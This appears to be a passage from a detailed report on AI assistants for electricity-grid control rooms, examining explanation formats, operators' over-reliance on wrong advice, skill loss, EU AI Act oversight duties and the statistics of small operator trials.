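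Bessa mentions a collaboration with AI-EFFECT, a European facility for testing AI, and possible further EU funding, so some of this work could continue elsewhere. Enlit's *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe's energy transition* describes what is probably part of the same facility, which works with TenneT and simulates realistic grid scenarios without risk to the live system. Its planned guidelines are meant to support studies of how people and AI make decisions in control rooms. If people who had not built the assistant ran those studies, operators might find the assistant easier to criticise.

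## What do operators need explained, and do explanations help?

An operator who receives a proposed plan may want to know what it does to the power flows, why the assistant chose it over another, how sure the assistant is, and when the assistant tends to be wrong. Most assistants explain only the first one or two of these. Experiments in other fields suggest that explanations help people understand what an AI is doing and make them rate it more highly. There is much less evidence that they help people decide whether to follow its advice. None of the grid trials described so far compared operators with and without explanations.

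### Four questions about one overload

Take the two parallel lines from the first section, each carrying 60 MW of its 100 MW rating, and suppose the assistant proposes the switching plan described there. These explanations would answer the four questions (the past failure rates are made up):

- What does it do to the flows? "Each of the two lines drops from 60 MW to 50 MW. If one trips, the other carries 100 MW, which is exactly its limit."
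- Why this and not something else? "Redispatching 20 MW gives the same flows but costs about €1,400 per hour. Moving only half as much power to the longer route would leave 110 MW on one line after a trip."
- How sure is the assistant? "The plan works if the wind is no stronger than forecast. With 10% more wind, one line would carry 110 MW after a trip. Forecasts like this one are too low by that much about one day in five."
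- When does it tend to fail? "When a line on the longer route was out for maintenance, 4 of the assistant's last 12 switching plans broke a limit in the full simulation."

An operator who saw only the first explanation could reasonably accept the plan, because 100 MW is within the limit. The third shows that the plan has no margin. The fourth covers the assistant's general record, which matters because an assistant can be very confident in a situation it handles badly.

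### What operators have asked for

Few operators have used an AI assistant, so most of their requests concern forecasts and automation in general.

In TenneT's control room, Koster found that forecasts show a problem without giving its cause. Operators work out the cause themselves from the weather, maintenance schedules and changes in demand. They also cross-check the software's output and their own choice before acting, because they are responsible for the result. Tools like GridOptions, which build on the output of other programs, move operators further from the raw data they need for this check.

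Responsibility also means being able to justify a decision to others, which an operator cannot do by saying only that the software ranked a plan first. Marot and colleagues list explainability and accountability among the things that a grid needs and that only humans can reasonably provide today.

The other studies of operators had mixed results. RTE's workshops led to a design that gives background information only on request. The eight users whom Viebahn and colleagues surveyed at TenneT differed in how much transparency they needed. PNNL's engineer wanted to know how reliable the recommender was.

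Svensson (2025), in *Being in Control*, provides more numbers, though on automation rather than on AI explanations. She interviewed 18 people in the Nordic countries who knew control rooms at TSOs, hydropower plants or nuclear plants, nine of whom were or had been operators. She also received 15 questionnaires from staff in Nordic TSO control rooms:

- 9 of the 15 were dissatisfied with their current support tools, and 4 were satisfied.
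- 6 thought the tools improved their overall job performance, and 6 thought they did not.
- 9 were optimistic about tools with more automation, and 3 were not.
- 12 expected such tools to make their tasks more efficient, and nobody disagreed.

Most respondents wanted more automation but disliked the tools they had. Several complained of unreliable tools and poor introductions to new ones. Participants in both studies said that when automation misbehaves, operators need to know what it was trying to do. But one respondent doubted that operators want to spend time learning how algorithms work to find the faults. Another said that operators double-check everything and would rather calculate once and trust the process. This person might prefer a tool that needs less checking to a better explanation.

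Svensson does not know how many people received the questionnaire, so the 15 who replied may be unusually interested or unusually annoyed.

Interviews in related professions address explanations more directly. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025) reports interviews in which air traffic controllers sorted 11 possible goals for seeking an explanation. It distinguishes transparency, which covers what a system is doing and how it works, from explainability, which covers why it did that and not something else. A tool could show all its calculations without making clear to a controller why it rejected the obvious option.

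In a questionnaire for *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks* (2024), operational and facility managers at energy companies preferred charts, simple mathematical explanations and what-if scenarios. They were open to giving up some accuracy for more transparency. Control-room operators might not accept that trade, since a less accurate plan can overload a line.

### Which technique answers which question?

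Developers of grid assistants can choose from several techniques. The table applies five of them to the two lines.

| Technique | What the operator would see | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated what-if | Flows before and after opening the coupler | What does it do to the flows? | Relies on the forecast |
| Comparison of options | Switching, redispatch and doing nothing, side by side | Why this and not another? | Covers only the options on the list |
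| Confidence score or alarm | The share of forecasts in which the plan works | How sure is it? | Misleads if the score is too high |
| Decision tree that imitates the agent | "If wind is above 100 MW and the longer route is available, open the coupler" | Why this one, and partly when it fails | May differ from the agent in rare cases |
| Counterfactual | "With less than 100 MW of wind, no action would be necessary" | Why this and not another? | Many such statements are possible |

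A what-if simulation applies the proposed action to a copy of the forecast grid and reruns the contingency analysis. It works for both learned agents and optimisers, and it checks the advice without depending on the assistant's reasoning. But it does not show why a learned agent chose the action, so the agent might find a good plan for a bad reason and rely on the same reasoning the next day.

A comparison of options is the most natural way to explain an optimiser's choice, because the scores shown are the actual reason for it. The table of plans in GridOptions works this way. Koster and colleagues describe it as evidence for and against each option, similar to what some researchers call evaluative AI. For a learned agent, the software puts the table together afterwards as a justification, and the agent may have used none of the numbers in it.

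A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated. For example, about 180 of 200 plans labelled "90% likely to work" should work. If only 150 do, operators who believe the label will check the plans too little. RTE's 2021 competition showed how hard it is for learned agents to raise good alarms. An optimiser has no built-in confidence score, but engineers can run its plan against, say, 50 versions of the forecast and show how many it works in.

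A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. To build one, developers run the trained agent on thousands of simulated situations, record the measurements and the action it chose each time, and fit a small tree that predicts the action. People can then read the tree, which they cannot do with a neural network.

The tree is only a copy of the agent, and it may be wrong when operators most need it. Suppose it agrees with the agent in 950 of 1,000 situations, but 40 of the 50 disagreements fall within the 60 most stressed situations. The tree is then 95% accurate overall but wrong in two thirds of those 60. Outside the control room, where a mistake does less harm, engineers could use the tree to look for strange rules.

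*AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures*, an AI4REALNET position paper (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), includes counterfactuals and feature importance among its research topics. Feature importance ranks measurements by how much they influenced the agent. For the two lines, it would probably rank their loading first, which the operator already knew. It would be more useful if it showed that the agent had relied on something irrelevant.

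### A robot that fails to make coffee

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested a type of counterfactual explanation for a learned agent. The agent has a model that predicts what happens after each action. The researchers trained a second model that takes an action and its result and generates the situation that should have come before. If a person expected the agent to do something else, this second model can generate the situation in which the agent would have done it.

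Seventy people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, watched videos of a simulated robot that failed at making coffee or did it inefficiently because someone had removed, moved or blocked an object. All of them saw four snapshots from each video. As an explanation, 37 participants, chosen at random, also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing what the robot had expected. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

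| What had changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Important object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Important object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Important object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The explanation group also reported more satisfaction, more trust and a lower workload on NASA-TLX. They took 3.55 minutes per scenario and the others took 3.68, which is not a significant difference.

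Accuracy improved a lot, but the task was close to spotting the difference between two pictures, one of which showed the scene as the agent expected it. Participants explained a failure they had already seen and never had to decide whether to follow the agent, as an operator must. The rise in trust is also not obviously good, since the agent had trouble in all four scenarios.

A grid version could still be useful. If the assistant proposed expensive redispatch where an operator expected switching, it could show that it would have chosen switching if both lines on the longer route had been available. The operator might then notice that the assistant was using an old maintenance record. But a grid has thousands of measurements, while the kitchen had only a few objects. The backward model also learns from the same data as the agent, so its pictures may be least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

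### Six ways to support a meal choice

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six kinds of support in a diabetes meal-planning task. Their 108 participants each answered 20 questions, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and finally with the AI's answer and one of the six kinds of support. The kinds were a text explanation, a visual explanation, confidence levels, a chance for participants to enter their own confidence, questions from the AI, and a chart of past performance. Eighteen people received each kind.

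The AI was right in 1,674 of the 2,160 cases, or 78%. The participants were right in 65% before they saw its answer and 68% afterwards, so they would have done better by copying it every time. But in 94 of the 203 cases where a participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, the participant switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's.

Confidence levels gave the clearest improvement in accuracy (p = 0.004). The improvement remains significant after a strict correction for testing six formats, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. Chen and colleagues report a significant improvement from text explanations in their abstract, but their results section instead reports one from visual explanations (p = 0.018), which would not pass the stricter threshold. Everyone received the support last, so some of the gains may come from seeing the question again.

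Changes in participants' ratings of the AI did not match changes in their decisions. People with visual explanations rated the AI as more reliable, but their measured engagement barely changed. With text explanations, ratings of both reliability and complexity rose. Confidence levels, the format with the best evidence of better decisions, did not significantly change ratings of trust or reliability. A TSO that chose an explanation format by asking operators which one they trusted more could easily choose one that does less to improve their decisions.

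*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes an older experiment that supports this, run by Bansal and colleagues in 2021 with over 1,500 participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, including when it was wrong, and did not significantly improve their performance compared with showing only the AI's confidence.

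### Why operators may respond differently

Neither of the 2025 experiments tested grid operators, and there are reasons to expect different results in both directions.

Unlike participants in the meal study, operators can check advice in a simulator, so a persuasive explanation may be less likely to mislead them and a good one may help them less. Operators also know their grid well, and knowing what normally works is their main defence against bad advice. Singh and colleagues invented coffee recipes with ingredients like lava so that common sense would not help their participants. If an explanation contradicts what operators know, they could catch an error by the assistant or reject a good but unfamiliar plan.

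Operators would use the same assistant for years, so they may start to skip an explanation format that helps in a 20-minute online session, as GridOptions users already did with drawings of familiar plans. A wrong choice in an online study also has no consequence comparable to a blackout.

### The cost of reading

Reading three options with 160 words of explanation each would take an operator about two minutes. The manual in PNNL's trial allowed 15 minutes for a fix, and the engineer in that trial often found even ACAT's terse advice too slow to read. Koster saw that operators under pressure watched little more than the bar charts of line loading, and concluded that extra information on longer-term issues was counterproductive at that point.

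The coffee experiment does not rule out that explanations add around half a minute per case. The measured times included watching a video and writing a comment, and they varied a lot between people.

An explanation that takes r minutes to read saves time if it prevents a failed attempt, which wastes f minutes, in more than r/f of cases. If a failed attempt wastes six minutes, a one-minute explanation has to prevent a failure in more than one in six cases, while a confidence score that takes five seconds to read has to do so in more than one in 72. The threshold is lower if a wrong action could damage equipment or cut off customers.

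This favours short explanations in real time, such as the predicted flows and a calibrated confidence score. Comparisons of options fit better into planning for the next day, when operators have hours to read them. Training can cover the assistant's typical failures. One TSO interviewee told Svensson that automation will move important decisions earlier, towards choosing the input data for the algorithms. Operators may then mostly need explanations of the data that went into a plan, while they can still correct it.

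## Do the trials show whether operators follow wrong advice?

The published grid trials don't show this, because none describes giving people advice that the researchers knew to be wrong, and none reports how many recommendations people accepted. In other fields, even experienced professionals often follow wrong advice. The designers of GridOptions say that showing operators several options instead of one reduces this risk. Experiments on that idea have had mixed results, and it offers little protection when every option relies on the same wrong forecast.

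### Four cases and two rates

An assistant's advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow it or reject it. In this invented example, ten operators each solve ten problems in a simulator, and the researchers make the assistant give bad advice on two of the ten:

| Invented data | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Advice was wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |

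Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject, here 20 out of 80, or 25%.

The choice of denominator matters, because those 8 mistakes are also 8% of all decisions, which sounds much less worrying than the 40% above. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of West Point cadets with the general public, reports that the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The 9.0% is 143 cases in a sample of 1,592, so it is comparable with the 40% only if everyone in the sample received wrong advice. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

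A log of live use would normally show only that operators followed 68 of the 100 recommendations. They could have followed 68 right ones and no wrong ones, for an over-reliance of 0%, or 48 right ones and all 20 wrong ones, for an over-reliance of 100%. Someone has to judge each recommendation afterwards to calculate either rate.

A trust score is even weaker evidence of whether operators follow wrong advice, because it doesn't record their decisions. An operator who gives an assistant 90 might still simulate every plan before acting on it, while one who gives it 40 might accept its plans on a busy evening because there is no time to think of a better one. Researchers can measure both trust and behavior by recording people's decisions as well as their ratings, as *Show me the evidence* (2026) did in a fact-checking experiment.

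Grid advice is also harder to mark as right or wrong than a quiz answer. A plan that would overload a line is clearly wrong, but one that works with four unnecessary switching moves is only worse than a plan without them, and an operator may carry out half of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists this as an open problem for measuring reliance on generative AI, where people no longer simply accept or reject an answer. Researchers would have to define wrong advice, and what counts as following it, before a trial's first session.

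### What the grid trials recorded

| Study | Wrong advice on purpose? | Record of what people accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| RTE's workshops | No, operators discussed mock-ups | No |
| RTE's 2021 competition | No operators took part | No |
| TenneT's GridOptions evaluation | No | No |
| PNNL's ACAT trials, 2022 | None described | Only a general remark that the engineer often ignored it |
| PNNL's 2023 paper | None described | No, but it compares penalties |
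| TenneT and TU Delft's prototype | No operators tested it | No |

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge the gap, and suggest that later tests of GridOptions should check whether operators detect a less ideal solution.

In their methods paper, Wenskovitch and colleagues at PNNL define "misuse" as relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" as rejecting its capabilities. But they didn't score ACAT's advice separately. ACAT repeatedly recommended load shedding, which was probably poor advice, so the trials may have included wrong advice by accident, without anyone counting it.

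In the 2023 paper by Anderson and colleagues, a person using the recommender received a lower penalty than the recommender alone in 83% of scenarios. Carrying out the recommender's plan unchanged would have given the same penalty, so people copied it exactly in at most about 17% of scenarios. This makes blind copying unlikely for that prototype. It does not give an over-reliance rate, because a plan with a lower penalty doesn't prove that the recommended one was wrong.

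### What happens in other professions

The clearest numbers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

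| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong.

Control rooms have produced less evidence of this kind. In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with a tool that detected conflicts between aircraft. Controllers did better with the tool when it was reliable. When it was imperfect, they detected one particular conflict better without it.

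Two newer experiments used similar tasks, but their participants may not have been professional controllers. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close to each other, with or without an aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice made them more accurate, while wrong advice made them less accurate and affected their response times. Based on their model, the researchers suggest that advice slows the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer, so people still look at the traffic before deciding but need more evidence to conclude that the aid is wrong.

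In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid called Caskade recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. Participants followed it in 75.3% of the trials where it was correct and 56.6% of those where it was wrong, an under-reliance of about 25% and an over-reliance of 57%. People who could see more of how the aid worked followed its wrong advice more often (60.6% against 51.3%), but the difference was not significant.

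Professional air traffic controllers also reject good advice. In one study, each controller received advice that supposedly came from a machine but actually replayed that controller's own earlier solution. Controllers rejected it in 25% of cases. Some of this may be inconsistency, since a person can solve the same conflict differently on different days. A follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, tests that explanation along with bias against automation.

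Grid operators can check a plan in a simulator, which the radiologists could not do. But operators in a hurry may skip the check, and a simulator that uses the same wrong data as the assistant will confirm the wrong plan.

The assistants in these experiments were also wrong more often than a TSO would accept. The radiologists' assistant, for example, was wrong in 30% of cases. If an assistant is wrong once in 200 plans, operators see fewer mistakes, but they also get little practice at noticing them and have good reason to stop looking. The 45.5% and the 57% are therefore not safe estimates for grid operators. The finding that expertise reduces the problem without removing it probably does carry over.

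Trials in a control-room simulator could measure whether operators follow wrong advice. In the process-plant experiment mentioned earlier, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, participants had to acknowledge an AI suggestion before following it. A grid trial could log the same acknowledgement and compare it with what the operator then switched. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), researchers argue that such tests should show people good, mediocre and poor AI performance, because testing the algorithm and the staff separately does not reveal how one affects the other.

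### The case for Evaluative AI

TenneT addresses over-reliance through the design of GridOptions. Viebahn and colleagues call this design a form of Evaluative AI, an approach that Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposed for decision support in general.

Miller compares two friends who give advice, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most AI assistants resemble Bluster, even when they explain their answers, because the explanation only justifies an answer they have already given.

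His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A recommendation makes people fixate on one option. They accept it or dismiss it without properly considering others.
2. Explanations don't solve this, because people often pay little attention to them.
3. Experts decide differently. They use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence about each. The best ones actively look for evidence against their favourite.
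4. An assistant should therefore help to narrow the options, then provide evidence for and against whichever one the person wants to examine. With no recommendation on the screen, there is nothing to accept blindly.

Miller supports the third step with a study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who kept an open mind did little better than those who fixated on their first idea.

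He limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and there is time to explore. Planning tomorrow's switching fits this fairly well, but responding to an overload that is already happening does not. He also concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort.

GridOptions follows only part of this design. It shows several plans with their strengths and weaknesses, which should make operators less likely to fixate on one. But operators can't enter a plan of their own, as Koster noted, so the tool can't give them evidence against their own ideas, which is Prudence's most distinctive feature.

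Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that the tool reduces over-reliance and under-reliance, but they predict this from Miller's theory and did not measure it. The same is true of the similar claim in the GridOptions evaluation.

### Two experiments with different results

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 302 lay people, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high from six features, such as age and location. A model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw evidence for and against all three price bands, also without a prediction.

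| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing evidence on all options instead of a recommendation reduced over-reliance by 20.6 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6.6 points. This trade-off was good in the experiment because the model was wrong so often. At these rates, evidence on all options reduces total errors only if the model is wrong in more than about 24% of cases (20.6 × p > 6.6 × (1 − p), where p is the share of cases in which the model is wrong).

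A grid assistant should be wrong much less often. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, the evidence display is better only if following wrong advice is at least six times as bad as rejecting right advice. That is plausible for a grid, where rejecting a good switching plan may mean paying for some redispatch and following a bad one may overload a line. But the calculation assumes people would behave the same way with a more reliable assistant, which nobody has tested here.

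Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. Participants received up to £6 extra for accurate estimates. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would give 0.25.

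| Type of help | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request (Evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The Evaluative AI group had the worst average, but the differences in Brier score were not significant, so the result shows neither benefit nor harm. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened the evidence every time. When they described how they had decided, they mentioned 1.6 of the individual's characteristics on average, while people without any AI mentioned 3.1. The evidence seems to have replaced some of their own thinking, although Miller's design was supposed to support that thinking.

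Le and colleagues showed the evidence on the screen by default, while Kornowicz hid it behind two buttons. This difference may matter for control rooms because operators using RTE's cockpit design, like Kornowicz's participants, would have to request background information.

In defence of Evaluative AI, neither study tested it on the people it was meant for. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because it comes from a machine, was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. All four of the surveyed studies that found no automation bias tested experts on such tasks. Grid operators might engage with the evidence more than online participants do, but they might also get tired of it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a study of clinical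 practice, notes that evaluating evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

### When every option is wrong

Weighing options can only reveal an error if the screen contains some sign of it. In GridOptions, that depends on the kind of error.

If the program puts too much weight on low loading and favours a plan with six switching moves, the operator can see the six moves in the table and choose a simpler plan. The table won't show whether a crew is working at a substation the plan relies on, but an operator who knows about the crew can choose a plan that uses other substations.

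A wrong forecast is much harder to spot, because it affects every plan at once. Suppose the forecast shows a line at 115% of its limit, and the tool offers three plans. If the flow turns out 10% higher than forecast, all three fail:

| Plan | Loading in the forecast | Loading if the flow is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 107.8% |
| B | 94% | 103.4% |
| C | 92% | 101.2% |

An operator who carefully compares the plans will choose C and still get an overload. The comparison may reassure the operator, because all three plans appear to keep the line below 100% and so seem to confirm one another, although they share one source of error. The 70 MW plant's declaration of 0 MW during Koster's visit to TenneT was an error of this type.

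Le and colleagues saw something similar with one house. The evidence pointed clearly to a medium price, but the true price was high. With no reason to do otherwise, all the participants chose medium.

Operators would need information from outside the plans, such as how old the forecast is, how it compares with the latest measurements, and how each plan performs under other forecasts. The day-ahead design by Koster and colleagues provides some of this information by testing plans against two diverging forecasts.

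Showing the assistant's confidence might also help, but the evidence is mixed. It improved decisions in the meal-planning study, while *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no benefit for people managing uninhabited vehicles. The researchers suggest that confidence may matter more when people have a second task, as grid operators usually do. A confidence score based on the same wrong forecast as the advice would also be wrong.

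A wrong-advice trial for grid operators should therefore include subtle errors as well as obvious ones. It could give some operators a plan that uses an unavailable substation, and others a set of plans that all rely on an outdated forecast. Operators who would notice the first error may well miss the second.

### Skills that fade after the trial is over

In thesis experiments with lay users, Zhang found that people were especially prone to over-rely on AI when decisions were difficult and after they had used it repeatedly. A trial held in an operator's first week with a tool may therefore underestimate later over-reliance.

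Loss of skill, which Marot and colleagues warned about in 2020, takes longer to develop. Operators who choose from a list practise recognising a good plan but not devising one, and new operators may never learn to devise one. De Rooij's (2025) thesis on air traffic control opens with the psychologist Peter Hancock's warning that people who rarely have to respond "will rarely respond when required". Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) lists deskilling, loss of vigilance and over-reliance among the risks of automating trains.

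A trial with a single session can't detect whether operators lose skill by relying on the assistant, because they arrive with the skills they built before the tool existed. Suppose an operator needs 10 minutes to solve a problem alone and 7 with the assistant. Two years later, the operator still needs 7 minutes with it but 15 alone. A trial in the first week would record a gain of 3 minutes. The extra 5 minutes the operator now needs alone would appear only if someone took the assistant away after two years and timed the operator again.

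Laboratory experiments on returning to manual control don't fill this gap. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task with one of two degrees of automation. Students can lose track of what is happening when software does the work, but they don't have professional skills built up over years that could decline.

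TSOs could detect skill loss with the same before-and-after test that co-learning needs. They could keep the cost modest by adding a few problems, to be solved without the assistant, to existing simulator training every six months. The tests could also show that operators' skills have improved, since some GridOptions users have learned switching actions by heart.

### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

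The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. A congestion assistant may or may not count as one. It helps prevent overloads, but the operator makes the decisions, and protection equipment works without it. An optimiser might not count as AI under the Act, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some mathematical optimisation software. A learned agent that recommends switching is more likely to fall under the Act.

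These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an EU amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of uses (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will generally apply to an assistant already in service by that date only if its design later changes significantly.

Article 14 sets no maximum for over-reliance and doesn't require providers to measure it. A provider might try to meet the clause on automation bias with a training course and an on-screen warning, without checking whether operators who know about the bias still follow a bad plan.

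## What can results from three to eight operators establish?

Three to eight operators are enough to find faults in an interface, and if everyone who uses a tool takes part, the results cover all its users. A group this small is far too small to show how often other operators would fail with the tool or follow its bad advice. Giving the same people more tasks adds less evidence than the number of tasks suggests. A larger experiment on a simulated chemical plant avoids some of these problems, but most of its participants were students.

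### One slip is enough to find a fault

One person running into an interface fault is enough to show that it exists. In the process-plant experiment mentioned in earlier sections, run at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, one participant tried to close a window and hit the emergency shutdown instead, because both buttons were blue. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team had already recoloured the emergency button after an earlier mix-up. Designers can fix this fault without knowing how often people would make the same mistake.

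Small groups are good at finding common faults and poor at finding rare ones. If a fault trips up each person with probability p, the chance that at least one of n people runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Share of operators the fault affects | Chance that 3 operators reveal it | Chance that 8 operators reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | over 99% |
| 30% | 66% | 94% |
| 10% | 27% | 57% |

Eight operators were enough to expose a problem like the one with GridOptions' substation drawings, and PNNL learned from just one engineer that bus numbers slow people down.

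### The ninth operator

All eight GridOptions users took part in TenneT's walkthrough, so its results describe those eight people on that day without sampling error. TenneT could use the results to decide whom to train, but predicting how a ninth operator would do is harder.

None of the eight failed a sub-task, but if every operator had a 31% chance of failing somewhere, eight in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). By the usual convention, researchers rule out only failure rates that would make the result less likely than that. The highest rate they can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

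| Operators tested, with no failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The true rate may well be much lower than 31%, but a TSO would have to test 59 operators without a failure to show that it is below 5%.

Even the 31% holds only if the eight are like a random draw from the operators in question. That is plausible for the next senior operator TenneT trains on the same grid, but not for an operator in France, who works with a different grid and had no part in designing the dashboard. The calculation also doesn't cover harder situations, because an operator who never fails in a quiet session with a researcher nearby might fail often during a storm.

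### Agreement and luck

Suppose three operators solve problems with and without an assistant, and all three are faster with it. If the assistant made no difference, each would have an even chance of being faster with it, so all three would be faster one time in eight, and all three would be slower one time in eight. The sign test uses only the direction of each person's change, so its p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the assistant has no effect) is 2/8, or 0.25, the lowest possible with three people.

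In a two-sided sign test, five operators whose results all go in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03, so a study needs at least six operators to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. With eight operators, one exception raises the p-value from 0.008 to 0.07.

Tests that use the size of each change can give lower p-values with three people. The usual one, the t-test, assumes the changes follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with three numbers.

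Wrong advice is even harder to study with so few people. Suppose each operator has a 10% probability of following a particular piece of wrong advice, and researchers test each operator once. With eight operators, there is a 43% chance that nobody follows it (0.9^8), and with three operators the chance is 73%. The researchers might then report that nobody followed the wrong advice, which would be accurate but misleading. They would need 29 operators to bring the chance of seeing no case below 5%.

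If one of the eight operators followed the advice, the observed rate would be 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 53%.

### Eighty-eight attempts by eight people

TenneT's eight operators each attempted 11 sub-tasks, making 88 attempts without a failure. Using 88 in the formula above lowers the upper limit from 31% to 3%, but this treats each attempt as if a different person had made it.

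Attempts by the same person are not independent, because an operator who understands the dashboard will probably get every sub-task right, while one who is confused by the first table may struggle with all of them. In the extreme case, where each person either always succeeds or always fails, the 88 attempts contain no more information than eight independent attempts.

The truth lies somewhere in between. If n people do k tasks each, and ρ is the correlation between two tasks by the same person, the results are worth roughly this many independent observations:

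n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, a plausible value chosen for illustration, TenneT's 88 attempts are equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 18%. Giving each operator more tasks soon stops helping. At the same ρ, eight operators who did a thousand tasks each would still provide the equivalent of only 16 independent observations, and PNNL's seven scenarios with one engineer are equivalent to fewer than two.

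### What a good rating leaves open

More participants would not fix a measurement that records the wrong thing. The ratings from the grid studies have several problems of this kind.

The workload score of zero in GridOptions came from a calm session, with no other condition to compare it to. One way to check whether such a rating measures workload is to give operators an easy task and a hard one and see whether they rate the hard one higher.

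Choosing skilled participants can raise a usability score a lot. GridOptions scored 91.7 with three operators, two of them picked for their skill. The other five operators were not asked to rate it. They might have rated it as highly as the first three did, but if they had given it a typical 68, the average for all eight would have been 77.

An anonymous questionnaire normally makes people less generous when they rate the work of developers they know, but with three respondents a colleague can often guess who gave a low mark.

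Finally, an operator can approve of a tool but rarely open it. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of research on switching, lists GridOptions as deployed in real control rooms, but its source is the 2024 paper by the tool's developers, so it adds no evidence that operators rely on the tool. In the Turin experiment, many participants who had an AI assistant on their screen followed the ordinary written procedures instead. Some turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time for the procedures. Others tried to follow both, found that the two seemed to conflict, and gave up on the AI.

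### Ninety-two people and a simulated chemical plant

The Turin experiment had more than ten times as many participants as TenneT's evaluation. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the design. The 92 volunteers ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23:

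- Group 1 had procedures on paper and a plain list of alarms.
- Group 2 also had alarms coloured by priority.
- Group 3 had the coloured alarms and procedures on the screen.
- Group 4 had everything in group 3 plus an AI assistant.

The assistant combined a model of the plant, built from physical equations and expert knowledge, with agents trained by reinforcement learning. It detected a fault, warned of what could happen, and showed a short list of steps adapted to the state of the plant.

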